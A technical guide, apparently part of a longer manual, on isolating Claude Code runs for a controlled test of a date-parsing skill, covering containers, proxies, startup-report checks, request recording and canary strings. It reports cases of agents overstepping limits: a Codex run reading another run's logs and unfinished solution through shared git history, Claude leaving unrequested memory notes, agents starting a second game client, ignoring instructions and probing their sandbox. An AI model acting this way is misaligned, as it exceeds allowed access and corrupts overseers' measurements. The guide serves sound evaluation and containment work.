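| Instruction files in parent folders | Yes | Only if the agent opens them | No |
| Project's instructions, skills, hooks and MCP servers | Yes | Only if the agent opens the files | Yes |
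| Organisation's policy | Yes | Probably | Only policy that follows the account |
| Account connectors | Yes, with a subscription login | No | Yes, with a subscription login |
| Inherited environment variables | Yes | Yes | Only those the tester passes |
| Old transcripts and temporary files | Yes, if the agent opens them | Yes, if the agent opens them | No |
| Git history of the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |

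### Preparing one of the 120 runs

The container and `--bare` each cover most of what the other misses, so this procedure combines them. The commands are for Linux with Docker, a container program. They assume an image called `agent-eval` that contains a fixed version of Claude Code, git, curl, the project's test tools and an unprivileged user named `agent`. This user's numeric ID should match the tester's so that both can write to the mounted folders. Anthropic documents the options individually but not together, so the tester should try the whole sequence once per arm before starting the series.

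Each run first gets its own folders:

```bash
RUN=$(mktemp -d /srv/runs/XXXXXXXX)
mkdir -p "$RUN/home/.claude" "$RUN/repo" "$RUN/pack/.claude/skills"
```

The `home` folder will be the agent's home directory and will contain an empty configuration directory. The `pack` folder will hold the skill file in the treated arm and nothing in the baseline arm. The random name matters because a process in a container can usually see the host path of a mounted folder, and a path such as `runs/with-skill-07` would reveal the arm.

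Next comes the list of environment variables. Docker doesn't copy the variables of the shell that starts it, so the tester can put the permitted ones in a file, here `/srv/eval/run.env`. Four are enough:

- `HOME`, with the value `/home/agent`
- `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`, with the value `/home/agent/.claude`
- `LANG`, with the value `C.UTF-8`
- `HTTPS_PROXY`, with the address of the network proxy set up below

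Without a container, testers can use `env -i` to start a program with only the environment variables listed on the `env` command line. A list of permitted variables is safer than a list of secrets to delete, because it also excludes secrets the tester has forgotten.

The only credential is the provider's API key. The Docker option `-e ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` passes the key from the tester's shell without showing its value on the command line. The agent can still read the key, so the tester should create a key for this test only, give it a low spending limit and revoke it afterwards.

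A relay outside the container could add the key to each request, so that the key stays hidden from the agent. The tester would need to point `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the relay. To keep tool search, Anthropic advises also setting `ENABLE_TOOL_SEARCH=true`, provided the relay passes on the parts of the messages that tool search needs.

The working directory inside the container is `/work/repo`. Only `/work` and `/` are above it, and the tester controls both through the image.

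### A repository copy without shared history

Each run needs its own git history store, because an agent can read other runs' work through a shared one. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) discovered this midway through the study they report in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, in which they had Claude Code and Codex CLI repeatedly improve a program that finds Quran verses in speech transcripts. One Codex run started in a git worktree, which shares its history store with the main repository. Through that store, the agent read the logs of an earlier study and the unfinished solution of a Claude run on another branch. Codex was in its `workspace-write` mode, which evidently didn't prevent this.

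Claude also twice saved memory notes for "future runs on this repo" without being asked. The notes had no effect, but only because no two runs used the same folder path. The agents' instructions had not forbidden any of this.

Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs and gave each new run its own repository with a single commit and no other branches, old logs or test data. In the first study, each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 memorised answers. After the redesign there were none. This drop can't be attributed to isolation alone, because they also added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, and stopped showing them the expected answers.

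For the date parser, these commands build a repository with one commit. `COMMIT` holds the ID of the version to test, and `date-parsing` is the skill's folder:

```bash
export GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL=/dev/null GIT_CONFIG_SYSTEM=/dev/null
export GIT_AUTHOR_DATE=2026-01-01T00:00:00Z
export GIT_COMMITTER_DATE=2026-01-01T00:00:00Z
git -C /srv/parser archive "$COMMIT" | tar -x -C "$RUN/repo"
rm -rf "$RUN/repo/.claude/skills/date-parsing"
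git -C "$RUN/repo" init -q -b main
git -C "$RUN/repo" add -A -f
git -C "$RUN/repo" -c user.name=eval -c user.email=eval@localhost \
  commit -q -m snapshot
grep -rl date-parsing "$RUN/repo"
```

`git archive` exports the files of one version without their history. An ordinary `git clone` also copies the history, which may include the real fix if the task is to fix an old bug. The export leaves out submodules and any files the project has marked `export-ignore`, so the tester should check that the tests still run.

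The last command searches for other mentions of the skill and should print nothing. Deleting the skill's folder doesn't make a clean baseline if an instruction to use the skill remains elsewhere, such as in the project's CLAUDE.md.

The first lines switch off the tester's personal git settings and fix the dates. Identical files then produce an identical commit ID, and `git -C "$RUN/repo" rev-parse HEAD` should print the same value for all 120 runs. Only the treated arm gets one more command:

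```bash
cp -r /srv/skills/date-parsing "$RUN/pack/.claude/skills/"
```

The rule against reusing folder paths applies to runs that share a home directory. If each run has a new home directory, the path inside the container can and should stay the same. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's system prompt contains details such as the location of the memory folder, so different paths would give the agents slightly different prompts.

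### Network access

The container needs to reach the model provider and nothing else. In Docker, an internal network has no route to the internet, and a proxy connected to both sides can let through the permitted address:

```bash
docker network create --internal evalnet
docker run -d --name proxy \
  -v /srv/eval/squid.conf:/etc/squid/squid.conf:ro ubuntu/squid
docker network connect evalnet proxy
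```

Squid is a common proxy program, and four lines of configuration are enough:

```text
http_port 3128
acl provider dstdomain api.anthropic.com
http_access allow provider
http_access deny all
```

Containers on the same network can contact each other, so simultaneous runs need separate networks. Network restrictions also block package downloads, so the image must already contain everything the task needs.

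An address filter can't stop a web search that the provider runs on its own servers, because the request goes to the permitted address. Bare mode leaves out the web search tool. In normal mode, the tester can remove it with `--disallowedTools "WebSearch"`. An agent that has the key and a route to the provider could also send its own request to another model, which is one more reason for a low spending limit.

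Before each run, the tester should check these boundaries from the agent's user account, because the tester's account may have different permissions.

```bash
docker run --rm --user agent --network evalnet \
  --env-file /srv/eval/run.env agent-eval bash -c '
  for f in /etc/claude-code /srv/eval /srv/runs \
           /{,work/}{CLAUDE.md,CLAUDE.local.md,AGENTS.md,.claude}; do
    [ -e "$f" ] && { echo "found $f"; exit 1; }
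  done
  curl -fs --max-time 5 --noproxy "*" example.com && exit 1
  curl -fs --max-time 5 --proxy "$HTTPS_PROXY" example.com && exit 1
  exit 0'
```

The check fails if it finds a policy folder, the tester's own files or an instruction file above the repository, or if it can load an outside web page. A run whose check fails should not count, even if its result looks normal.

### Launching the run and hashing the home directory

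A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If the contents change, so does the hash. This function lists every file in a folder with its hash, followed by the subfolders and links:

```bash
snap() (
  cd "$1" && {
    find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} +
    find . ! -type f -printf '%y %p %l\n'
  } | LC_ALL=C sort
)
```

The tester records the home directory, including the configuration directory, before and after the run:

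```bash
NAME="run-$(basename "$RUN")"
snap "$RUN/home" > "$RUN/before.txt"

docker run --name "$NAME" --user agent --network evalnet \
  --env-file /srv/eval/run.env -e ANTHROPIC_API_KEY \
  -v "$RUN/home:/home/agent" -v "$RUN/repo:/work/repo" \
  -v "$RUN/pack:/work/pack:ro" -w /work/repo agent-eval \
  claude --bare -p "Fix the failing date parser in this repository." \
    --model claude-opus-5-5 --add-dir /work/pack \
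    --strict-mcp-config --mcp-config '{"mcpServers":{}}' \
    --dangerously-skip-permissions \
    --output-format stream-json --verbose > "$RUN/stream.jsonl"

snap "$RUN/home" > "$RUN/after.txt"
diff "$RUN/before.txt" "$RUN/after.txt"
docker diff "$NAME" > "$RUN/container-changes.txt"
docker rm "$NAME"
```

Both arms use this command, and only the contents of `pack` differ. The two MCP options restrict Claude Code to an explicit list of servers, which is empty here. Any settings the test needs should be in one file that the tester passes with `--settings`. The option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off approval prompts, which nobody could answer in a scripted run. Using it is reasonable only because the container limits what the agent can reach.

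The first trial run in the treated arm should show whether the agent can find and open the skill. According to Anthropic's documentation, skills from an added directory load in bare mode. However, the agent has only a shell and file tools in that mode, so it may use the skill differently than in a normal session.

The file `before.txt` should list only the home directory and the empty `.claude` directory. It has no dates or host paths, so `sha256sum "$RUN/before.txt"` should print the same value for every run in both arms. A different value means something else was in the home directory before the agent started.

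The files in `after.txt` will differ from run to run, because Claude Code writes session data with new names and times. The tester should check the list of changes for unexpected files, such as a memory note, a new settings file or a plugin. A note can't affect the next run, which has its own home directory, but it shows that the agent tried to leave one.

`docker diff` covers the rest of the container, including most packages installed during the run and files in `/tmp`, which Kassis's harness didn't clear. It omits mounted folders, so the home directory needs its own list. Matching hashes show only that the runs began with the same files. They don't cover policies and connectors that arrive over the network.

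### Clues in the task itself

An agent can sometimes find an answer by working out where the task comes from. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested Codex agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Early versions of the harness exposed enough information for an agent to find a game's true name, search the web or start a second copy of the game client, where it could have practised moves that didn't count towards its score. Rodionov saw one clear case of unintended access to information and one apparent use of a second client, and excluded all results from those versions.

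The revised harness closed each of these routes:

- The game's true name no longer appears in files, process arguments, environment variables or server replies that the agent can see, and nothing there mentions ARC.
- The agent runs in an isolated container without general internet access, and a proxy permits only the addresses that Codex needs.
- Codex's own web search is off, in addition to the network restriction.
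- The game server refuses a second client.

Rodionov calls these measures engineering controls, not a formal security proof. An agent could still try to edit its own configuration to switch web search back on, although Rodionov never saw this happen. A model might also recognise a public game from the screen.

Instructions alone would have been less reliable. In the same experiments, Codex occasionally restarted a level despite instructions in the prompts not to.

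*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a later framework that puts the agent and the task in separate containers. The task's server can read the agent's working folder, but the agent cannot directly access the task's code. The tester of the date parser can do something similar by keeping the hidden tests out of the agent's container. After the agent exits, a second container receives the finished repository and runs the tests. This container should use its own copies of the test files, because the agent may have changed the ones in the repository.

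### Clean conditions and everyday use

Running Claude Code in bare mode, with an empty home directory and no internet, tests whether the skill helps an agent that has few other resources. Developers don't use Claude Code this way at work, and the team may want to know whether the skill helps in their normal set-up, where the result can differ.

In the earlier example, where a personal instruction file gave the same advice as the skill, the skill added 5 points with that file loaded and 20 without it. Both figures are correct, but if the team's CLAUDE.md contains the same advice, reporting 20 points as the benefit to the team would overstate it by a factor of four.

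Removing parts of a harness can also change scores directly. Rodionov changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it met a difficulty, and a script would then tell it to continue. The average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings, although the agent also used more tokens. If such a small change can affect scores, removing most tools and all project instructions could too.

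To measure everyday use, the tester should keep the container but fill it with a fixed copy of the team's normal set-up. Both arms get the same CLAUDE.md, plugins and settings, and the first hash list confirms that the home directories match. The skill goes into the repository's `.claude/skills/` folder before the commit, in the treated arm only. The Claude Code part of the command then becomes:

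```bash
claude -p "Fix the failing date parser in this repository." \
  --model claude-opus-5-5 --setting-sources user,project \
  --strict-mcp-config --mcp-config /work/pack/team-servers.json \
  --dangerously-skip-permissions \
  --output-format stream-json --verbose
```

The option `--setting-sources` loads the copied user settings and the project's shared settings but leaves out personal settings specific to the project. The file `team-servers.json` lists the MCP servers that the team uses, and the proxy must permit their addresses. The tester can start every run with the same saved notes in memory or with none, but notes from one run should not carry over to the next.

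Running the comparison in both environments takes 240 runs instead of 120 and still may not show whether the two effects differ. Suppose each of the four groups has 60 runs, and the true pass rates are 40% and 60% in the stripped environment and 55% and 60% in the team's own. The effects are then 20 and 5 points. The standard error of the 15-point difference between them is about 13 points, so chance could easily hide it. A tester who can only do 120 runs will usually learn more by choosing one environment and naming it with the result.

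Cost may influence the choice, since bare mode requires an API key or a cloud provider's account. Rodionov ran Codex on nine subscriptions for a total of $1,800. In preliminary tests with an API key, the provider reused much less of the text it had already processed, and the bill was about five times what Rodionov had expected from the subscription runs. The ratio may be different for Claude Code, so the budget for 120 runs should be based on a few trial runs.

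## Reading the startup report and the requests actually sent

The launch command for the date-parser runs saves Claude Code's output in `stream.jsonl`, with one JSON event per line. The startup report, near the top of the file, lists the model, tools, servers and plugins that the harness has loaded. A tester can compare this report with a list written in advance and reject a run that has the wrong configuration. But the report doesn't include the text of the prompt, so it can stay the same even when an instruction file has leaked into the prompt. To see that text, the tester has to examine the requests that the harness sends to the model provider.

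### The fields of the startup report

Claude Code's startup report has the type `system` and the subtype `init`. The table combines the type definitions Anthropic published in June 2026 with fields from its later documentation.

| Field | Contents | What an unexpected value can mean |
|---|---|---|
| `claude_code_version` | Version of the harness | An update took place between runs |
| `model` | Model selected at the start | A default or a setting replaced the intended model |
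| `apiKeySource` | Origin of the sign-in credential | The run used a different sign-in method and may have connectors |
| `permissionMode` | How the harness handles actions that need approval | The harness may refuse commands in one arm and allow them in the other |
| `tools` | Names of the available tools | The agent can do more or less than the design says |
| `mcp_servers` | Name and status of each server and, since version 2.1.274, where its definition came from | A server leaked in or failed to connect |
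| `mcp_server_errors` | Servers that the harness skipped because of a faulty definition | The agent lacks a server it should have |
| `plugins` | Name and folder of each loaded plugin | A plugin leaked in or is absent |
| `plugin_errors` | Plugins that failed to load, fully or in part | The agent lacks some of the intended set-up |
| `skills`, `agents`, `slash_commands` | Names of skills, subagents and commands | The treatment leaked or never arrived |
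| `output_style` | Selected style of response | A settings file changed the agent's instructions |
| `betas`, `fast_mode_state`, `capabilities` | Optional features of the provider's service and the harness | The runs used different features or versions |
| `cwd` | Working directory | The run started in the wrong folder |
| `session_id`, `uuid` | Random identifiers | Nothing, because they differ in every run |

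Names in the startup report sometimes differ from those in the documentation. The tool that starts subagents is now called `Agent`, but the report still lists it as `Task`, according to Anthropic's November 2026 SDK reference. The June type definitions also lacked `plugin_errors`, although Anthropic had described that field in May. A tester should take exact names from the output of the installed version.

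The two error fields matter because a scripted run can lose part of its set-up and still finish normally. If a server's definition is faulty, Claude Code skips the server and continues. Someone running the command in a terminal sees a warning, but a program that captures the error output doesn't receive one, so `mcp_server_errors` is the only sign of the problem. Anthropic notes that this field is available from version 2.1.219. A plugin can also load without one of its parts, such as its hooks file, so a plugin listed in `plugins` may not have loaded completely.

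A server can also be listed as `pending` at startup when the agent already has its tools. When a script passes servers with `--mcp-config`, Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds by default for them to connect before the first turn. Anthropic describes an exception for remote servers whose tool list Claude Code saved in an earlier session. These appear as `pending` and connect when the agent first uses them. Setting `MCP_DISCOVERY_CACHE=0` turns off the saved lists, which removes one reason that statuses differ between otherwise identical runs.

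A script should find the report by its type and subtype, because other events can come before it. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation mentioned only plugin installation events, which Claude Code writes if `CLAUDE_CODE_SYNC_PLUGIN_INSTALL` is set. By September, it referred more broadly to "startup events". A script that reads only the first line might get an installation event with no `tools` or `mcp_servers` field, treat both as empty, and pass a contaminated baseline run.

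### Comparing expected and actual lists

For each field, let E be the set of entries the design calls for and A the set in the report. The missing entries are those in E but not in A, and the extra entries are those in A but not in E. The check has five steps:

1. Before the first run, write one file of expected values for each arm.
2. After each run, select every event with type `system` and subtype `init`. Void the run if there is none.
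3. For each field, compute the missing and extra entries. Treat a single value, such as the model, as a set with one entry.
4. Treat an absent field as empty, because Claude Code omits `plugin_errors` when nothing failed.
5. Void the run if any field has a missing or extra entry.

The expected values should come from the test design. A trial run can supply the exact names, but the tester has to read its report line by line. If the tester copies the report unread, any leak in the trial run becomes part of the expected values, and the check will miss the same leak in later runs.

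Here is a short invented example. The file for the baseline arm, `expected-baseline.json`, contains:

```json
{
  "claude_code_version": "2.1.309",
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "permissionMode": "bypassPermissions",
  "tools": ["Bash", "Edit", "Read"],
  "mcp_servers": [],
  "skills": [],
  "plugins": []
}
```

Suppose someone starts one baseline run in normal mode with a subscription login and forgets the two MCP options. The invented report, which is much shorter than a real one, reads:

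```json
{
  "type": "system",
  "subtype": "init",
  "claude_code_version": "2.1.309",
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "permissionMode": "bypassPermissions",
  "tools": ["Bash", "Edit", "Read",
            "mcp__claude_ai_Gmail__search_threads"],
  "mcp_servers": [{"name": "claude.ai Gmail", "status": "connected"}],
  "skills": [],
  "plugins": []
}
```

In `stream.jsonl`, the whole report is on one line. This Python script makes the comparison:

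```python
import json, sys

VARIES = {"type", "subtype", "uuid", "session_id"}

def entries(value):
    if value is None:
        return set()
    if not isinstance(value, list):
        value = [value]
    return {json.dumps(v, sort_keys=True) for v in value}

expected = json.load(open(sys.argv[1]))
events = [json.loads(line) for line in open(sys.argv[2]) if line.strip()]
reports = [e for e in events
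           if e.get("type") == "system" and e.get("subtype") == "init"]
if not reports:
    sys.exit("VOID: no startup report")

void = False
for report in reports:
    for field in sorted((expected.keys() | report.keys()) - VARIES):
        want = entries(expected.get(field))
        got = entries(report.get(field))
        for item in sorted(want - got):
            print("missing", field, item)
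            void = True
        for item in sorted(got - want):
            print("extra", field, item)
            void = True
sys.exit(1 if void else 0)
```

If the tester saves it as `check.py`, the command `python3 check.py expected-baseline.json "$RUN/stream.jsonl"` prints:

```text
extra mcp_servers {"name": "claude.ai Gmail", "status": "connected"}
extra tools "mcp__claude_ai_Gmail__search_threads"
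```

Both lines have the same cause. The run is void even if the agent never searched the mailbox, because the design called for an agent without that tool. The script also flags any field that isn't in the expected file, so it catches fields that appear after an upgrade.

The file for the treated arm should also list `date-parsing` under `skills`, and under `slash_commands` if the trial run shows it there. If a mistyped path keeps the skill from loading, the script prints the skill as missing. The share of treated runs with this error is m in the formula for the measured effect. The share of baseline runs that list the skill is a lower limit for c, since an agent could also find the file without the harness listing it.

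Connectors turn up in ordinary sessions. Claude CLI Mastery's *Stream Protocol*, an unofficial guide, reproduces the output of a simple prompt that needed no tools. The startup report in that output, from version 2.1.74, lists `claude.ai Notion` and a browser tool called `chrome-devtools` as connected servers.

### What the report leaves out

The startup report consists mostly of names and statuses, so a matching report doesn't prove that two agents received the same prompt.

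| Not in the report | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| Names and text of instruction and memory files | The `/context` breakdown or a log from the `InstructionsLoaded` hook, then the full request |
| Text added by hooks | Hook messages in the stream or a debug log, then the full request |
| Usage notes supplied by MCP servers | The `/context` breakdown, then the full request |
| Servers and tools that arrive or disappear later | Later requests in the same run |
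| Tool descriptions that load on demand | Tool searches in the stream and the requests that follow them |
| Effort level and most other settings | Explicit options in the launch command, then the full request |
| A change of model during the run | The model named in each response |
| What the provider does with a request | Only what the provider returns, such as the model name and token counts |

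Claude Code can break down the contents of its prompt if the tester sends `/context` as the prompt. Since version 2.1.232, the response has included the breakdown as structured data:

```bash
claude -p "/context" --output-format stream-json --verbose |
  jq 'select(.type == "assistant") | .context_usage // empty'
```

The tester should do this once per arm, in a separate trial session with the same options as a real run. The SDK's `getContextUsage()` function returns a similar breakdown, showing how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) each memory file, skill description, subagent and MCP tool takes up. It also returns how many skills Claude Code found and how many it included in the list for the model. If the second number is smaller, some skills were left out for lack of space, possibly including the one under test.

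To record what loaded in a particular run, which a trial session can't show, a tester can attach a logging command to `InstructionsLoaded`, a hook event that Claude Code triggers when it loads an instruction file. The log can include files that load late, such as a `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder. Both arms need the same hook, and the tester should confirm that it works in the chosen mode by running a trial with a known instruction file.

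Hooks can change the prompt. According to Anthropic's type definitions, a `SessionStart` hook can add text to the context, supply a first user message, or make Claude Code search for skills again after the hook has installed some. The startup report has no field that lists hooks or their output. However, the definitions include separate stream messages for a hook's start, progress and response, so the tester should look for these in `stream.jsonl` and investigate any that aren't expected from the test design.

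The list of tools can also change during a run. If tool search is on and a server finishes connecting while the agent is working, Claude Code includes the names of that server's tools in the next request. A connected server can announce a new set of tools, which Claude Code then fetches. If a remote server disconnects, a scripted run tries to reconnect five times and then continues without it. Anthropic says that after a temporary fault, Claude Code may keep trying in the background for about half an hour, or about a day for some servers, and the tools return if it succeeds. Two runs with the same startup report can therefore have different tools ten minutes later. The clean set-up for the date parser avoids these changes because its server list is empty.

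The startup report that Claude Code gives a script omits the effort level, which controls how much reasoning the model does. A user's settings file can save a default level for each model. If one arm runs on a machine with a saved default of `high` and the other on a machine with none, the arms may differ in effort even though their reports match. Passing the same `--effort` value in every run prevents this.

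The model can change as well. If it refuses a request, Claude Code can retry on a fallback model and keep using that model for the rest of the session. This command counts the stream messages from each model:

```bash
jq -r 'select(.type == "assistant") | .message.model' \
  "$RUN/stream.jsonl" | sort | uniq -c
```

Subagents may legitimately use another model, so a second model name in the output is a reason to check which agent produced the messages. The `modelUsage` field in the final event also gives totals per model, including subagents and most internal calls.

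### Checking the size of the first request

The provider returns the number of input tokens with every response. Two runs with the same model, harness version and set-up should have almost the same count for their first requests. An instruction file that leaks into the opening prompt raises that count, even though the file doesn't appear in the startup report.

The provider counts newly processed text separately from text that it stores in a cache or reads from one. The tester has to add all three numbers, because the split depends on whether a recent run sent the same text:

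```bash
jq -n 'first(inputs | select(.type == "assistant"))
  | .message.usage
  | .input_tokens + .cache_creation_input_tokens
    + .cache_read_input_tokens' "$RUN/stream.jsonl"
```

The command uses the first response because the `usage` total in the final event covers all the main agent's work in the turn, so it depends on how many steps the agent took.

In a hypothetical example, three clean baseline trials each start with 6,840 tokens and three clean treated trials each start with 6,905. The 65 additional tokens are the skill's name and description. A baseline run that starts with 6,905 tokens has probably received the skill's description, and one that starts with 7,412 has received 572 extra tokens from something else. If the startup report for the 7,412-token run matches the expected values, the likely sources are an instruction file, a hook or a server's usage notes.

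In everyday mode, the date, the git status and saved notes can change the token count slightly, so the tester should first measure how much it varies over several clean trials. Using the count alone, the tester will miss leaks smaller than that variation, leaked text that replaces other text of equal length, and anything that loads after the first request. Counts from different models aren't comparable, because models can divide the same text into different tokens.

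An unusual count is a good reason to inspect a run, but it doesn't identify the cause. A matching request is stronger evidence than a normal count.

### Recording the requests

The Squid proxy in the network set-up can't record requests because the harness encrypts its traffic to the provider, so Squid can read only the destination address. With a recording proxy, the harness sends its requests to the proxy instead of the provider. The proxy reads and saves them, then forwards them to the provider over its own encrypted connection.

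The open-source program mitmproxy can act as such a relay. This short script, `save.py`, saves the body of each request and passes responses on without delay:

```python
def request(flow):
    if flow.request.path.startswith("/v1/messages"):
        with open("requests.jsonl", "ab") as log:
            log.write(flow.request.content + b"\n")

def responseheaders(flow):
    flow.response.stream = True
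```

The tester starts the relay with:

```bash
mitmdump --mode reverse:https://api.anthropic.com \
  --listen-port 8080 -s save.py
```

The relay runs in its own container, connected to both the internal network and the internet as Squid was. If that container is named `api`, the tester adds `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://api:8080` to `run.env`. The tester should then block connections to the provider in Squid, because an agent with the API key could otherwise bypass the relay. The script saves only request bodies and omits the headers, which contain the key. The bodies can still contain source code and any secrets the agent has read, which affects how long the tester should keep them.

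Each run needs its own relay or some other way to tell its requests apart. Claude Code may also send small helper requests, so the first line of the log isn't necessarily the agent's opening prompt. The following command extracts the first request that contains tools:

```bash
jq -S -s 'map(select((.tools // []) | length > 0))[0]
  | {model, system, tools, messages}' requests.jsonl > first.json
```

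The tester can compare the resulting files with `diff`. Two baseline runs should differ only in details such as the date. Apart from such details, a treated run should differ from a baseline run only in the skill's description. Any other differing text is a leak or an unplanned difference, and the request contains its exact wording. Later requests show what entered the prompt during the run, and the tester can search all the requests for planted marker strings.

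Claude Code can also log its requests without a relay. Anthropic's release notes list an environment variable, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, that makes it emit full request and response bodies. This avoids changing the provider's address, but the log comes from the program under test. If the logging destination is on another machine, the network has to allow connections to it. The tester should also check that the log doesn't cut off long requests.

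### A recording set-up for seven harnesses

Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Zero Attack*, used a recording proxy to establish what content had reached the model in a security experiment. They tested seven harnesses, including Claude Code 2.1.309 and Codex CLI 0.163.0, with six models each. A local gateway translated between the three request formats that the harnesses and models used. The proxy was between the harnesses and this gateway, so it recorded the same kind of log for every harness.

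Agents could not bypass the recording. Each run had a session key that worked only with the recording proxy, which exchanged it for a key that the gateway accepted. The proxy refused any request without a registered session key. These restrictions were necessary because the agents probed their environment.

Each run had its own unprivileged user account, a new working directory, private home and temporary directories, and a reduced set of environment variables. Agents couldn't list the folder that contained the working directories. Qin and colleagues deleted the account's files before and after each run and stopped its remaining processes at the end. Besides the request log, they recorded disk use every 20 milliseconds and took a snapshot of every file the account owned. These records include information missing from the requests, such as a file that the agent wrote and never mentioned.

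The proxy recorded requests before they reached the gateway, which replaced every image attachment with a text notice and requested a high level of reasoning effort. The proxy's log therefore contains what the harness sent, which can differ from what the model received. A tester who uses a gateway that changes requests should record them on both sides of it.

### How a relay can change the test

A run with MCP servers can lose tool search if it uses a relay without `ENABLE_TOOL_SEARCH=true`. Claude Code then loads tool descriptions at the start and may give the agent the extra tool `WaitForMcpServers` for servers that are still connecting. It also no longer tells the model which servers failed.

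The tester can check for such changes by doing a few trial runs with and without the relay. The startup reports and the input-token counts of the first requests should match. If they don't, the recorded runs show how the agent behaves with the relay, and the test description should include the difference.

The example names the relay's container `api` because agents can usually read its address, and a name such as `recorder` or `eval-proxy` could suggest to them that they are in a test.

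Even a complete record of the requests sent doesn't show what the provider does after receiving them. The provider might add text to a request, run a web search on its own servers or change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. The response may show some of this, such as search results. For the rest, the tester can only run both arms in the same period, in mixed order, so that a change at the provider is likely to affect them equally.

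### Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and harnesses without a report

In late 2025, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI reported much less at startup than Claude Code. The first event from `codex exec --json` contained only a conversation identifier. Gemini CLI's `stream-json` output began with an `init` event that gave a session identifier and the model. Neither event listed tools, servers or instruction files. Both programs have changed since then, so a tester should check the first lines of output from the installed version before relying on this description.

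The model name in a startup event isn't sufficient either, because a second model may also take part, as in Dhuri's Gemini CLI runs.

When a harness reports little or nothing, the tester can construct a startup report from the first recorded request. For Codex CLI, which uses OpenAI's Responses format, the relay has to save requests to a different path, and the prompt is in the fields `instructions`, `tools` and `input`. The tester can then compare the names in `tools` with the expected ones, as with Claude Code's report. A request contains any text or tools that plugins and hooks have added by that point, which is what affects the agent, but it doesn't list the plugins or hooks by name.

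Some harnesses run on a vendor's servers and don't let the user change the provider's address. With these harnesses, the tester can check only the configuration files and the output. Asking the agent to list its tools and instructions may reveal an obvious leak, but the agent can omit or invent items, so its answer can't show that a run was clean. The published result should name the harness and state that nobody outside the vendor could verify what the agent received.

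## Planting positive and negative canary strings

A recorded request contains every word the harness sent, but often doesn't show where those words came from. If a baseline agent's prompt advises running the full test suite, the advice could come from the skill file, a personal instruction file or the harness itself. A canary is a random string that the tester plants in one source and nowhere else, so finding it in a run identifies that source. A positive canary goes into a source the agent should receive, to show that the check can detect what loads. A negative canary goes into a source the agent should not receive, so finding it in a run proves a leak.

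The canaries described here are strings used to detect what an agent receives during a run. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recommend planting them in every part of a test environment that an honest agent has no reason to read. If an agent reproduces one, they argue, nobody should trust its score. Benchmark authors also use "canary" for strings that they publish with test items so that developers can keep those items out of training data.

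### Designing the strings

Suppose the date-parsing skill file exists both in the project and in the tester's personal configuration directory. If each copy has its own canary string, a hit shows which copy to remove, whereas a shared string would show only that the skill leaked.

Planting new strings in every run helps trace leaks between runs. If a string from run 12 turns up in run 40, something from run 12 survived, such as a memory note. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a study of malicious skill files, uses different fake credentials in each test run so that a hit identifies both the skill and the run. However, new strings make the starting files differ between runs, so the tester should record the hash of the home directory before planting them.

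*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses strings of the form `CANARY_{KIND}_{SUFFIX}`, where the suffix is six random letters or digits. There are about 2.2 billion such suffixes, so among 1,200 strings, enough for ten sources in each of 120 runs, the chance that any two suffixes match is about 1 in 3,000. But an agent that reads the word "canary" may realise it is in a test. A string of sixteen random hexadecimal digits avoids the word and is too long to occur by accident. The list that links strings to sources should stay outside the container.

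A skill file needs at least two canary strings, one in the description and one in the body, because the body enters the prompt only when the agent opens the skill.

A long file also needs a string near each end. In wshoffner.dev's *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*, an agent opened a 142-line `AGENTS.md` with a command that printed only the first 60 lines, so it never saw the section most relevant to its task. A single string on line 1 would have made it look as if the agent had seen the whole file.

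When testers cannot edit a source, such as an organisation's policy or a third-party plugin, they can search for distinctive text it already contains. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) uses paths, web addresses, commands and file names from real skills as markers. It discards any marker that occurs in more than three documents of its collection or in a baseline run without the skill. Of 694 skill files, 61 contained no usable marker.

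### The four outcomes

| Positive canary | Negative canary | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Absent | The check can detect loaded text and found no leak | Pass |
| Seen | Seen | A forbidden source reached the agent | Fail |
| Absent | Seen | A forbidden source reached the agent and the intended one did not | Fail |
| Absent | Absent | Nothing loaded, the log is incomplete or the search is broken | No result |

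If neither string appears, that doesn't show that the run was clean, because an empty log file would give the same result. *From Instructions to Exploits* likewise doesn't count a run as evidence that a skill is harmless if the agent refuses the task or never reaches the relevant step.

The same principle applies to network limits. Before an agent starts, the harness in *RecreationWorld* (2026), a collection of computer-use environments, checks that the model provider is reachable. If it has a suitable address to test, it also checks that the agent can't connect to that address directly. A dead network connection would pass the second test but not the first. If either test fails, the harness aborts the run.

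For the date parser, the tester can check automatic loading with a probe run, a short run whose only purpose is to test the set-up. After preparing the folders for a baseline run, the tester plants four strings:

```bash
plant() {
  local s; s=$(openssl rand -hex 8)
  mkdir -p "$(dirname "$2")"
  case "$2" in
    */SKILL.md)
      printf -- '---\nname: %s\ndescription: Project note %s\n---\n' \
        "$(basename "$(dirname "$2")")" "$s" > "$2" ;;
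    *) printf 'Project note %s\n' "$s" >> "$2" ;;
  esac
  printf '%s\t%s\n' "$1" "$s" >> "$RUN/keys.tsv"
}
plant positive-skill "$RUN/pack/.claude/skills/release-notes/SKILL.md"
plant personal-skill "$RUN/home/.claude/skills/date-parsing/SKILL.md"
plant user-file      "$RUN/home/.claude/CLAUDE.md"
plant project-file   "$RUN/repo/CLAUDE.md"
```

The baseline agent should not receive the date-parsing skill, so the positive canary is in a harmless extra skill loaded the same way as the date-parsing skill. The other three files are decoys that `--bare` should keep out of the prompt. In a test of everyday use, the project's `CLAUDE.md` should load, so its string would be a positive canary instead.

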